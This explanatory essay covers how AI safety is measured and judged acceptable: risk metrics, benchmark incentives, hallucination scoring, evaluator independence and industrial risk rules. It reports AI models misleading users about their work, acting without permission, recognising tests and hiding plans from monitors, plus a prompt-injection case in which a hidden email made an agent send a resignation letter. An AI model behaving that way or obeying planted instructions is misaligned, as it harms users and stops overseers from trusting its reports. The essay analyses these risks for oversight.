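| Measure | What it shows | How the number can improve without any gain in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | The total damage to expect, on a scale that allows comparisons between harms | The company picks low estimates of exposure or severity |
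| Attacker effort | What it costs to get past the safeguards | The company hires weak attackers, or reports only its best-defended category |
| Time to detect and repair | How long a weakness stays usable | Staff start the clock late, or block one wording and call it a repair |
| Incident rate | How often harm happens in real use | Staff look less carefully, or narrow the definition of an incident |
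| Recurrence after updates | Whether old repairs survive in new versions | The developer trains the model on the very cases it uses for checking |

**Expected harm** is the most complete of the five and the hardest to estimate. Yu and colleagues work through an example about copyright, for a platform with a thousand users a day who each send ten messages:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Messages per year | 3.65 million |
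| Share that attempt a jailbreak | About 1% |
| Share of those that succeed in getting protected text | 0.6% |
| Share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit | 0.2% |
| Typical award | $31,591 |

Multiplying these gives about $14,000 a year. Yu and colleagues get $10,000 because they round each factor to a power of ten, or to half of one. They stress that this is an illustration. For example, they had no figure for how many jailbreaks concern copyright, so they counted all of them.

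The last row is probably the largest problem. Most awards in the data lay between $345 and $2.9 million, and $31,591 is the middle of that range on a scale where each step multiplies the amount by ten. The average is well above that middle value because a few enormous awards pull it up. If the awards follow a bell curve on that scale, the average is around $400,000, and the expected loss rises to about $175,000 a year. A company that wanted a small number could truthfully report the typical award and understate its expected loss more than tenfold.

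The calculation also covers only what the platform might have to pay. It implies roughly 219 infringements a year, of which fewer than one leads to a lawsuit, but the writers may lose money on the others too. Expected harm should include damage to everyone, though a company has better records of its own costs than of other people's losses.

Some researchers object that this kind of multiplication doesn't suit AI, because serious failures come from interactions between people, software and institutions rather than from one part failing at a known rate. Yu and colleagues answer that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers use such estimates to find the largest risks and then add safety margins for what they have left out. That is a good defense of using the estimates to set priorities, but a weaker one of quoting a single total.

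**Attacker effort** can be measured in the hours or dollars that experts need to find a universal jailbreak, as in tests by the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI. But once somebody posts a jailbreak online, other people can reuse it. If it costs $14,000 to find and 10,000 people use it before the developer blocks it, the cost is $1.40 per person. Attacker effort is therefore of little use without the next measure.

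**Time to detect and repair** best describes the work of managing a problem. Suppose thieves find a new trick for getting customers' addresses from a shop once every 30 days on average, and staff need 3 days to notice and block each one. The addresses are then exposed about a tenth of the time. The shop could halve this by making new tricks take twice as long to find or by responding twice as fast, and responding faster may be cheaper.

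The average detection time can look too short because it leaves out leaks that staff never notice. The shop can get around this by planting leaks. Several times a day, a colleague makes the assistant reveal an invented customer's address and records how long the staff take to notice. The colleague knows when each leak began and can count the ones the staff miss.

**Incident rates** come closest to what people care about, since they count what happened to real customers. They also depend on somebody noticing, and planted leaks help here too. Here are two invented months with the same number of conversations:

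| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Real leaks that staff found | 12 | 6 |
| Planted leaks that staff found | 180 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Estimated real leaks | 12 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 13 | 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 |

To the finance director, leaks seem to have fallen by half, but they have probably risen slightly. The correction works only if planted leaks are about as hard to spot as real ones, so the colleague should copy the methods of real thieves.

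A falling incident rate can be misleading even when nobody cheats. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that the most worrying AI failures are those that weaken people's ability to notice and correct errors. After months of good answers, people check less, and their trust can grow faster than the system's reliability justifies. A company may keep a human reviewer who has neither the time nor the evidence to disagree with the system. People would then report fewer incidents as they came to trust the system more, whether or not it had become safer. Kasneci and Kasneci offer a framework and don't measure how common this problem is, but the mechanism is plausible enough that a falling incident rate should come with evidence that people are still checking for errors.

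An incident rate can't be used to predict a first disaster. A company worried that its AI could help someone develop biological weapons therefore has to rely on measuring how much effort an attacker needs to get that help, and how quickly its staff catch test attempts planted among real traffic.

**Recurrence after updates** is the easiest of the five to measure. The shop keeps a list of every trick it has blocked and tries them all again whenever the supplier changes the model. If 20 of 400 old tricks work again after an update, the recurrence rate is 5%, and the staff know which repairs to redo. This kind of check can catch changes like the drop in OpenAI's scores on some mental health tests after an update to ChatGPT.

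Old benchmarks are also useful for detecting regressions. Two AIMS entries in the Stanford catalog, *AIR-Bench 2024* and *HarmBench*, list these refusal tests as saturated. Even so, if a model that used to refuse 99% of a test's requests suddenly refuses 90%, something has probably gone wrong.

For this to work, the shop has to keep the rest of the test fixed. Yu and colleagues note that scores can change with the wording of a prompt or the version of the AI model that grades the answers, so a drop might come from the grader. They advise recording the exact versions and settings of everything involved. The shop should also keep some rewordings of each trick hidden from the supplier. If the model resists the original 400 messages but fails on the rewordings, the supplier has taught it to recognize the messages without fixing the weakness behind them.

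## How do the two views change what researchers and companies have reason to do?

A supplier that teaches its model to recognize the shop's test messages is responding to what the shop counts. Economists have studied this kind of response for decades. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they could measure part of an employee's work and pay for that part.

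### A bonus for one of two harms

One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect what the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity and good writing. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave her geography students answers to the statewide tests to improve her performance rating.

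Suppose the shop's supplier has a safety team with 50 working weeks a year to divide between two harm categories: leaked addresses, which have a benchmark, and bad replies to customers in distress, which don't. The team fixes the easiest faults first, so $n$ weeks of work on either category prevent $10\sqrt{n}$ incidents a year. The supplier then offers the team a bonus for every leak it prevents.

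| The team's situation | Weeks on leaks / replies | Leaks prevented | Bad replies prevented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus; cares equally about both harms | 25 / 25 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| The bonus makes a prevented leak count double | 40 / 10 | 63 | 32 | 95 |
| Cares only about the bonus | 50 / 0 | 71 | 0 | 71 |

The team in the last row looks best on the benchmark. It prevents 21 more leaks than the team without a bonus, but it also lets through 50 bad replies that the other team would have prevented.

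Holmstrom and Milgrom proved their starkest result about a case like the last row. A homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not how much care goes into it. Work done without any care is worth nothing. The contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how to divide them between speed and care, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible division. If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, however small, the contractor earns more by spending every hour on speed. The homeowner then gets nothing of value, so the best contract has no bonus.

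Real safety teams are probably closer to the middle row, because many people who do this work care about harms that nobody counts. A bonus may also lead them to work more. If the team in the middle row worked 60 weeks instead of 50, it would prevent 104 incidents, slightly more than the team without a bonus. Work on one harm sometimes helps with the other. A logging system that staff build to catch leaks might also show them the bad replies. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that rewards make more sense when work on one task helps with another.

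When tasks compete for an employee's time, an employer can weaken the reward or forbid some distractions. It can also split the jobs, giving one employee the tasks that are easy to measure and another the rest. An AI company could pay a leak team by results and pay a separate team a fixed salary to work on replies to people in distress. But a manager still has to decide how many people each team gets, and if that manager's bonus depends on the leak score, the manager has a reason to favor the leak team.

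### Working towards a finish line

People who think a problem can be solved have good reason to want a benchmark for it. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that good benchmarks make research goals concrete and tractable, and can start large community efforts. A graduate student can publish a paper by beating the best published score, and a company can advertise the same result. Chen and colleagues' AI agents needed public scores to test 150 methods for repairing a fault.

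The same rewards tempt teams to claim success early. A team that wants to announce a success will prefer a narrow test to a broad one, and some teams present gains in capability as gains in safety. Once a benchmark saturates, researchers can't get a paper out of raising the score further, even if the harm continues outside the test. Similarly, many officials in the Americas thought they had already reached their goal for measles and saw no reason for extra effort.

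In AI research, this claim rests mostly on argument. Researchers could test it by checking whether papers and grants about a harm drop sharply after its benchmark saturates, or whether hiring committees give less credit for maintenance than for new methods. Prizes raise the same worry about narrow tests because a sponsor must define winning in advance, but that worry also rests on argument.

Some evidence suggests that researchers don't adopt a benchmark just because it exists. According to the AI Index, a 2025 survey of the field quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, benchmarks for made-up facts "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community."

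The figures on funding and staffing are too rough to support firm conclusions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a documentary's estimate that more than 20,000 people work on AGI and fewer than 200 focus specifically on AI safety. It also reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Neither figure shows how much of this effort goes to solving safety problems and how much to keeping solved ones from recurring.

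Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest a way to have targets without a final one. They count "nines of reliability". If a system works with probability $p$, its number of nines is

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. By this measure, GPT-6 Sol had four nines against direct prompt injections but only about one and a half against injections hidden in outside material. Hendrycks and Mazeika think that adversaries and surprises prevent any real system from being perfectly reliable, but that engineers can keep adding nines. Each extra nine makes the expected time until a catastrophe humanity couldn't recover from ten times longer, so the tenth nine is as worthwhile as the second.

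This always gives researchers a record to beat, but it is hard to show that they have beaten it. By the rule of three, showing four nines of reliability takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and showing six takes about 3 million, so a company could be tempted to claim a nine that it hasn't tested for.

### Working without one

A company that expects to manage a problem has reason to pay for work that benchmarks don't reward, such as log review and incident-response drills. But it is hard to get credit for this work, because when it goes well, nothing happens. Few journals would probably be interested in a paper reporting that a company's incidents stayed at last year's level, even though the result would interest the company.

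The managed view can also give companies an excuse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that competition pushes companies to release systems before testing them adequately, and that companies accept known risks when profits are at stake. A company that did this would have an incentive to claim that nobody could have fixed the resulting problems.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's comparison between prompt injection and scams. Training people can help against scams, which exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, but prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models, and only the developer can look for a technical fix. The Decoder argues that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that it's fine for agents to fall for scams because people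 do.

OpenAI based its case for continuous hardening on attacks that its automated attacker had found. In one, an email in the user's inbox contained hidden instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation letter. OpenAI then gave all Atlas users a version of the agent trained to resist such attacks. Each new kind of attack gives OpenAI's engineers a concrete target, so people managing a problem can have targets too, although OpenAI sets these for itself.

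As The Decoder points out, users can't repair a language model. But a technical flaw may have no complete fix, and OpenAI would have misled people by promising one. OpenAI's incentives depend more on who pays when an attack succeeds. Banks don't expect to end card fraud, but they keep working to reduce it, partly because American law limits a customer's liability for unauthorized credit card charges to $50. If users bear the whole loss when an agent sends their money to a thief, the developer has less reason to prevent it, whether or not it calls the problem solvable.

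Published numbers would also make it harder for companies to use "managed" as an excuse. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson declined to say whether the Atlas update had measurably reduced successful attacks. The company has since published attack success rates for later models, which lets outsiders see whether its work is reducing them.

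*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) makes the more general case for imperfect, continuing work. Karnofsky feared that research could take decades to produce mature methods for managing AI risk, so he suggested that companies publish rough commitments early and keep improving them, as they do with software. He expected these commitments to be poorly explained and justified at first. He thought critics might do better to look at how often a company revises its commitments, and whether it lists and eventually resolves the open questions, than to attack the lack of rigor.

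Counting revisions would give people some credit for upkeep, but companies could game the count, since a revision can weaken a commitment as easily as strengthen it. A company's list of open questions seems a better thing to judge, because people could see if the company never resolved any of them.

### When guessing beats "I don't know"

A badly chosen score can draw attention away from a harm, and in the case of made-up facts, it may help cause the harm. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that models keep inventing facts partly because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", as many school tests do.

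Under that rule, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, and declining to answer earns none. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about one time in 365, scores higher on average than saying "I don't know."

The paper proposes stating a confidence target, $t$, in the instructions and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Declining still earns zero. A guess now earns, on average,

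$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering pays only for a model that is more confident than the target. With $t$ at 0.5 a mistake costs 1 point, at 0.75 it costs 3, and at 0.9 it costs 9. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

Suppose two models take a 100-question test and both know the answers to 60. One declines to answer the remaining 40. The other guesses on those 40 and gets 4 right.

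| Penalty for a mistake | Model that declines | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| None, as on most benchmarks | 60 | 64 |
| 1 point ($t$ = 0.5) | 60 | 28 |
| 3 points ($t$ = 0.75) | 60 | −44 |
| 9 points ($t$ = 0.9) | 60 | −260 |

Of the ten influential benchmarks the paper checked, nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts. The paper therefore calls for changing how popular benchmarks are marked, rather than just adding another benchmark about false statements. A developer whose model did well on the new benchmark would still lose points on all the others whenever the model honestly declined to answer.

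According to OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, no model will ever answer every question correctly, because some questions are unanswerable, but false statements aren't inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. If the way evaluations are scored causes much of the problem, people could greatly reduce it by agreeing to change the scoring.

There are several objections to the rule, some of which the paper itself raises. The rule gives every mistake the same penalty, whether it is a wrong birthday or a wrong dose of medicine. It also doesn't fit long answers that mix true and false statements. The ideal penalty would depend on how much harm a mistake does in a particular use, which can't be determined for a general benchmark. The thresholds would therefore be somewhat arbitrary, though stating them in the instructions at least makes the marking fair.

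A more basic objection is that a model's confidence may not match how often it is right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a similar rule and points out that it provides an incentive but doesn't make the model's confidence accurate. A student who always feels 95% sure will answer every question even when a mistake loses 9 points, no matter how often the answers are wrong.

Recent experiments suggest that this is a real obstacle. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. With $t$ at 0.75, the models declined to answer 20% of the time on average when the prompt stated the rule. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more often, but the rate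 fell by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the offered phrase and ignoring the threshold.

Moon then gave the models a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where following the rule perfectly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the models scored 0.037. So they had another problem besides not knowing how likely they were to be right.

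Larger models may do better. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the argument. Moon reports that all four declined more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, they all scored lower than a model that declined every question, as did all 12 of Moon's small models at 0.75. A leaderboard that used only this rule could therefore rank a model that answers nothing first, so it would also have to show how many questions each model answered.

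Developers might train models to follow the thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) aims to train a single model that can follow any target. It reports that one earlier team trained a model on randomly chosen targets and failed to get a consistent strategy. Another team argued that a single model has too little capacity to learn the best behavior for every penalty at once.

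Popular benchmarks don't seem to have changed much. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that still gave no credit for uncertainty two months after the proposal, though all eight were among the nine the original paper had counted. In April 2026, Kalai and colleagues still described accuracy as a dominant headline measure.

Some newer tests do report guessing separately. One of them, AA-Omniscience, includes a "hallucination rate": of the questions a model didn't get right, the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. The website Live in the Future lists this rate for two models from 2026, as 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 got 57% of all the questions right, so it answered about 37% wrongly and declined only about 6%. (The website divides 86 by 57 to get 1.5 wrong answers for every right one,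 but those percentages have different bases, and the correct figure is about 0.65.) These numbers are second-hand, but the wide gap between the two models' rates suggests that developers have some choice about how much their models guess.

The arithmetic of the marking rule is beyond dispute, but it is less clear how much of the harm the rule causes. To find out, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with each kind of marking, and compare how many false statements the two versions made to real users.

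### Who pays the evaluator?

Even a good test can give a misleading result if the person running it has a reason to please the company. Outside evaluators depend on AI developers for access to models, and some also depend on them for money. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may find it harder to get access to the next model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators face an imbalance of power and potential conflicts of interest.

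In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that the pledges did not specify who would fund the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to.

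An embedded evaluator can watch how a company trains a model and talk to its staff, instead of testing only the finished product. This makes it harder for the company to prepare a model for a known test, and easier for evaluators to find out whether an incident was isolated or part of a pattern. But the company can end a voluntary arrangement, so evaluators still have a reason to avoid offending it.

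Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, so Accenture has more to lose than its evaluation fee if it upsets Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, gives the evaluators more independence. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees will get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Evaluators can't own Anthropic shares or take its funding. Anthropic can't forbid METR to publish its analysis, though it can ask METR to redact information in categories defined in advance, such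 as user data and details of the models' design. METR therefore won't lose funding from Anthropic if it publishes embarrassing findings, but it still needs Anthropic's permission for access.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators learn less from employees who are afraid to speak, even with good formal access.

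Laws could take some of these choices away from companies. Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits of developers. When a law requires outside audits, a company can no longer avoid a bad report by keeping auditors out. It may still look for a lenient auditor, though, and auditors who want next year's contract have a reason to be lenient. California's AB 1405 would have auditors enroll with the state and let people report misconduct, so an auditor who wrote a false report to please a client would risk losing future work.

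Requiring developers to hire auditors, or keeping a register of auditors, does not change who pays the auditors. A regulator could change this by collecting a fee from every developer and using it to pay auditors that the regulator assigns, so that auditors would not need to please the developers they audit.

Even those auditors could report only what they knew how to measure. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the specific settings of a test. An official audit might cover leaks because there is a good test for them, and leave out replies to people in distress because clinicians disagree about those. The supplier's safety team would then have a new reason to spend all 50 weeks on leaks.

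## When can a developer or regulator treat a safety problem as addressed?

Treating a safety problem as addressed means accepting the risk that remains, at least for now. An auditor can confirm that the shop's assistant leaks one address per 200,000 conversations, but somebody else has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the order that established standards follow. An organization first sets criteria for how much risk it will accept, then identifies and analyzes the risks, compares them with the criteria, and reduces any that are too high. If a company set its limit after seeing the results, it could always choose one that it passes.

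### Tolerable risk in older industries

British law requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call the test ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a coal miner's death, a court explained that a company may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety Executive, the regulator, added rough numerical bands in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

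| A person's risk of death per year | What the regulator expects |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity stops, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | The company reduces the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Usually no further precautions |

Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of 100 neighbors to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death per year, which is in the middle band. A new alarm would halve the risk for 20 years, so it would prevent 0.01 deaths on average. If the company values preventing one death at £2 million, the alarm is worth £20,000. The company should still buy it for £30,000, because the cost isn't grossly out of proportion to the benefit, but it could reasonably refuse to pay £2 million. The law sets no exact ratio of cost to benefit above which a company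 may refuse.

The company makes this assessment first, but the regulator can challenge it and a court can overrule it. In court, the company has to prove that it did what was reasonably practicable. The assessment reopens when somebody invents a cheaper alarm, even if the plant is no more dangerous than before.

Safety integrity levels, from the international standard IEC 61508, apply to protective equipment such as a valve that closes automatically when a tank is nearly full. Each level limits how often the equipment may fail when it is needed.

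| Level | Permitted chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

If the tank would overflow every 10 years without the valve, and the company tolerates one overflow every 50,000 years, the valve may fail at most once in 5,000 uses, which means it has to meet level 3.

This calculation requires knowing how often the dangerous situation arises and how often the protection fails, and AI developers seldom have good figures for either. Yu and colleagues argue that benchmark scores aren't a substitute, because the share of failed test items isn't the chance of failure in real use. Taken at face value, GPT-6 Sol's failure rate of nearly 3% against hidden prompt injections would put it in level 1, the lowest. Even that is generous, because attackers can change their injections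 to get past the protection, a problem the valve didn't have.

For software, IEC 61508 relies largely on prescribed development methods, such as detailed specifications and code reviews, because testing alone can't demonstrate very low failure rates. AI developers can't simply borrow these methods, since nobody writes a language model's behavior line by line.

Regulators could borrow more from ALARP, the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". British inspectors usually start by asking whether a company follows industry good practice, which they can judge without a failure rate. FAR.AI found that some developers already used defenses against every weakness it exploited in other companies' models. A regulator could ask xAI why Grok 4.5 lacked them, and xAI would have to show that adding them would cost far too much for the protection they gave.

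### Cannot do it, or will be stopped?

AI companies have mostly adopted a different rule: they name a dangerous capability in advance and promise stronger safeguards once a model has it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model with a High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A Critical capability also requires sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

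Under a rule like this, a company can call a risk acceptable because the model can't do the dangerous thing, or because it can but the safeguards are sufficient. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model had reached the CB-1 threshold, which concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. Anthropic therefore relies on safeguards for known weapons and on the model's limited ability to help with novel ones.

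The conclusion that a model lacks an ability and the conclusion that its safeguards are sufficient can fail for different reasons. The first may be wrong because the tester didn't know how to bring the ability out, or may become wrong when somebody gives the model better tools. The second can fail when somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. It also fails if thieves copy the model, because they can run it without the company's filters. The copy would still lack any ability that the original lacked.

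OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, accounts for the first problem by treating a single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound. A low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, while a high score leads to further checks by experts. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

This is roughly what happened with GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that the model might have a Critical ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said the company was holding back its largest reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence of alignment. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, which means that with suitable tools it can find new security holes in many well-defended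 systems and work out how to attack them, largely by itself.

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, with restrictions on its use for cyberattacks. So a model can be released even after it crosses the most serious threshold. The decision then depends on whether the safeguards are good enough rather than on what the model can do, and "sufficiently minimized" doesn't set a numerical standard for safeguards.

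METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies' early policies set conditions for halting development when safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic weakened its commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

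### Making the argument explicit

A system's safeguards usually can't be reduced to one number, so a developer can instead write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to older safety-critical industries. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), "safe enough" means that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide what risk is acceptable before the argument can succeed.

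Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. It suggests a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, supported by an argument that others can check.

Four claims about OpenAI's models, listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, illustrate how the parts fit together. In November 2026, OpenAI asked Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, to assess whether OpenAI's models could work against the company undetected. The evidence in the table comes mainly from records OpenAI agreed to share, and the last column gives some obvious doubts.

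| Claim | Evidence to examine | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Training didn't reward subversion | Training data and records of changes to training | The scoring program may have rewarded tricks that nobody noticed |
| Strong tests don't provoke subversion | Test results and attacks by experts | The model may have recognized the tests |
| Models haven't attempted subversion in internal use | Behavior that monitors flagged | Monitors may have missed attempts |
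| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Tests of the monitoring systems | A model may learn to keep its plans out of its written reasoning |

The third claim depends on the fourth. A year without a flagged attempt is reassuring if the monitors would catch nine attempts in ten, but means little if they would catch only one in ten. One bad monitor could therefore undermine two of the four claims, which someone might miss if they saw each claim ticked off separately. Writing out the argument makes this dependence easier to notice.

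Safety cases can also become paperwork. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. Many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as a way to document that. A list of serious doubts, written by someone who was free to conclude that the aircraft was unsafe, might have been more useful than more evidence in its favor.

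On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies be required to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model (one of the most capable models). This requirement is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it stops short of a full safety case. The paper described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", since each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict.

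The guidelines are still fairly specific. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three kinds of protection:

- For alignment, developers clean up the training tasks and penalize models that exploit flaws in them.
- For containment, they let partly trained models attack the company's own isolated test environments, after a safety analysis, and close the holes that the models find.
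- For monitoring, they keep records that nobody can alter and watch for misbehavior as it happens.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes a process in which several senior managers review the safety case and each can veto the training run. The managers in charge of training also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, training pauses automatically. The automatic pause is a good rule because it reopens the question of whether the run is safe even when nobody is available to respond.

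The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model, inside or outside the company. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought following all of them would be a large improvement but not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about relying on a list of known risks. He also wanted an attempt to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This seems right, since a stopped attempt reveals something about the model and the next one may not be stopped.

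### Acceptance criteria in the European Union

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, each developer defines and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, which must include measurable risk tiers and a safety margin. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer has to reduce it before going ahead.

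OpenAI applies the code through its governance framework. For biological and chemical threats, a model reaches tier 2 if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches tier 3 if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI compares a model with these tiers, considers how likely and how large the harm would be, and makes "a holistic judgment".

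The tiers mostly describe what a model can do, whereas the British bands describe how likely somebody is to die. Two companies could agree that a model was in tier 2 and still disagree about whether its safeguards made the risk acceptable. For harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, OpenAI's framework doesn't yet have settled tiers. The company argues that monitoring after release works better for this than testing beforehand. It may be right, but then it should say what findings would lead it to restrict or withdraw the model.

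Under the most useful requirement, which is less prominent, OpenAI writes down why it considers the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". The code also has developers update their reports to the EU's AI Office when something undermines the justification, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. The European Commission can intervene if a developer breaks the law, but the developer first decides whether the risks are acceptable.

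### The model that OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI made such a judgment when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, handled complex jobs by itself and showed less "model laziness". But in internal tests it was more likely to mislead users about what it had done, continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

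Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model keep working when a task gets hard and making it stop at the limits of its authority. Jain said the new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within those limits and reporting honestly (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Jain described the bar in words instead of giving a failure rate, but OpenAI could more easily compare the new model with the one its customers already had, and the new model did worse. A rule against releasing a model that is worse in an important respect works even if nobody knows the true failure rate, but small declines can add up. If a company tolerated 5% more deception in each new model, the tenth update would deceive people about 63% more often than the original. The company can avoid this by also comparing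 every new model with the same old one.

The case also shows why capability thresholds aren't enough by themselves. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it had crossed the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, but held back its successor because of that model's behavior.

OpenAI gave no new release date, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, still described the model as held back. OpenAI hopes to train later GPT-6 models from the same base model. The problem therefore remains open, and any later model from that base should have to pass the same tests, whatever its name. OpenAI has said the case was separate from its September pause in training its most capable models, which ended on October 1.

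The rules differ in who can overrule the first decision and in what counts as evidence.

| Rule | Who decides | Main evidence | What reopens the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALARP | The company; a regulator or court can overrule it | Estimated risk, cost of precautions, good practice | Better or cheaper precautions; new evidence of risk |
| Safety integrity levels | The operator's engineers, with independent assessment | Failure probability, frequency of use, development methods | Changes to the equipment; more failures than expected |
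| Capability thresholds | The developer's leadership | Tests of abilities and safeguards | A more capable model, better tools, a new jailbreak |
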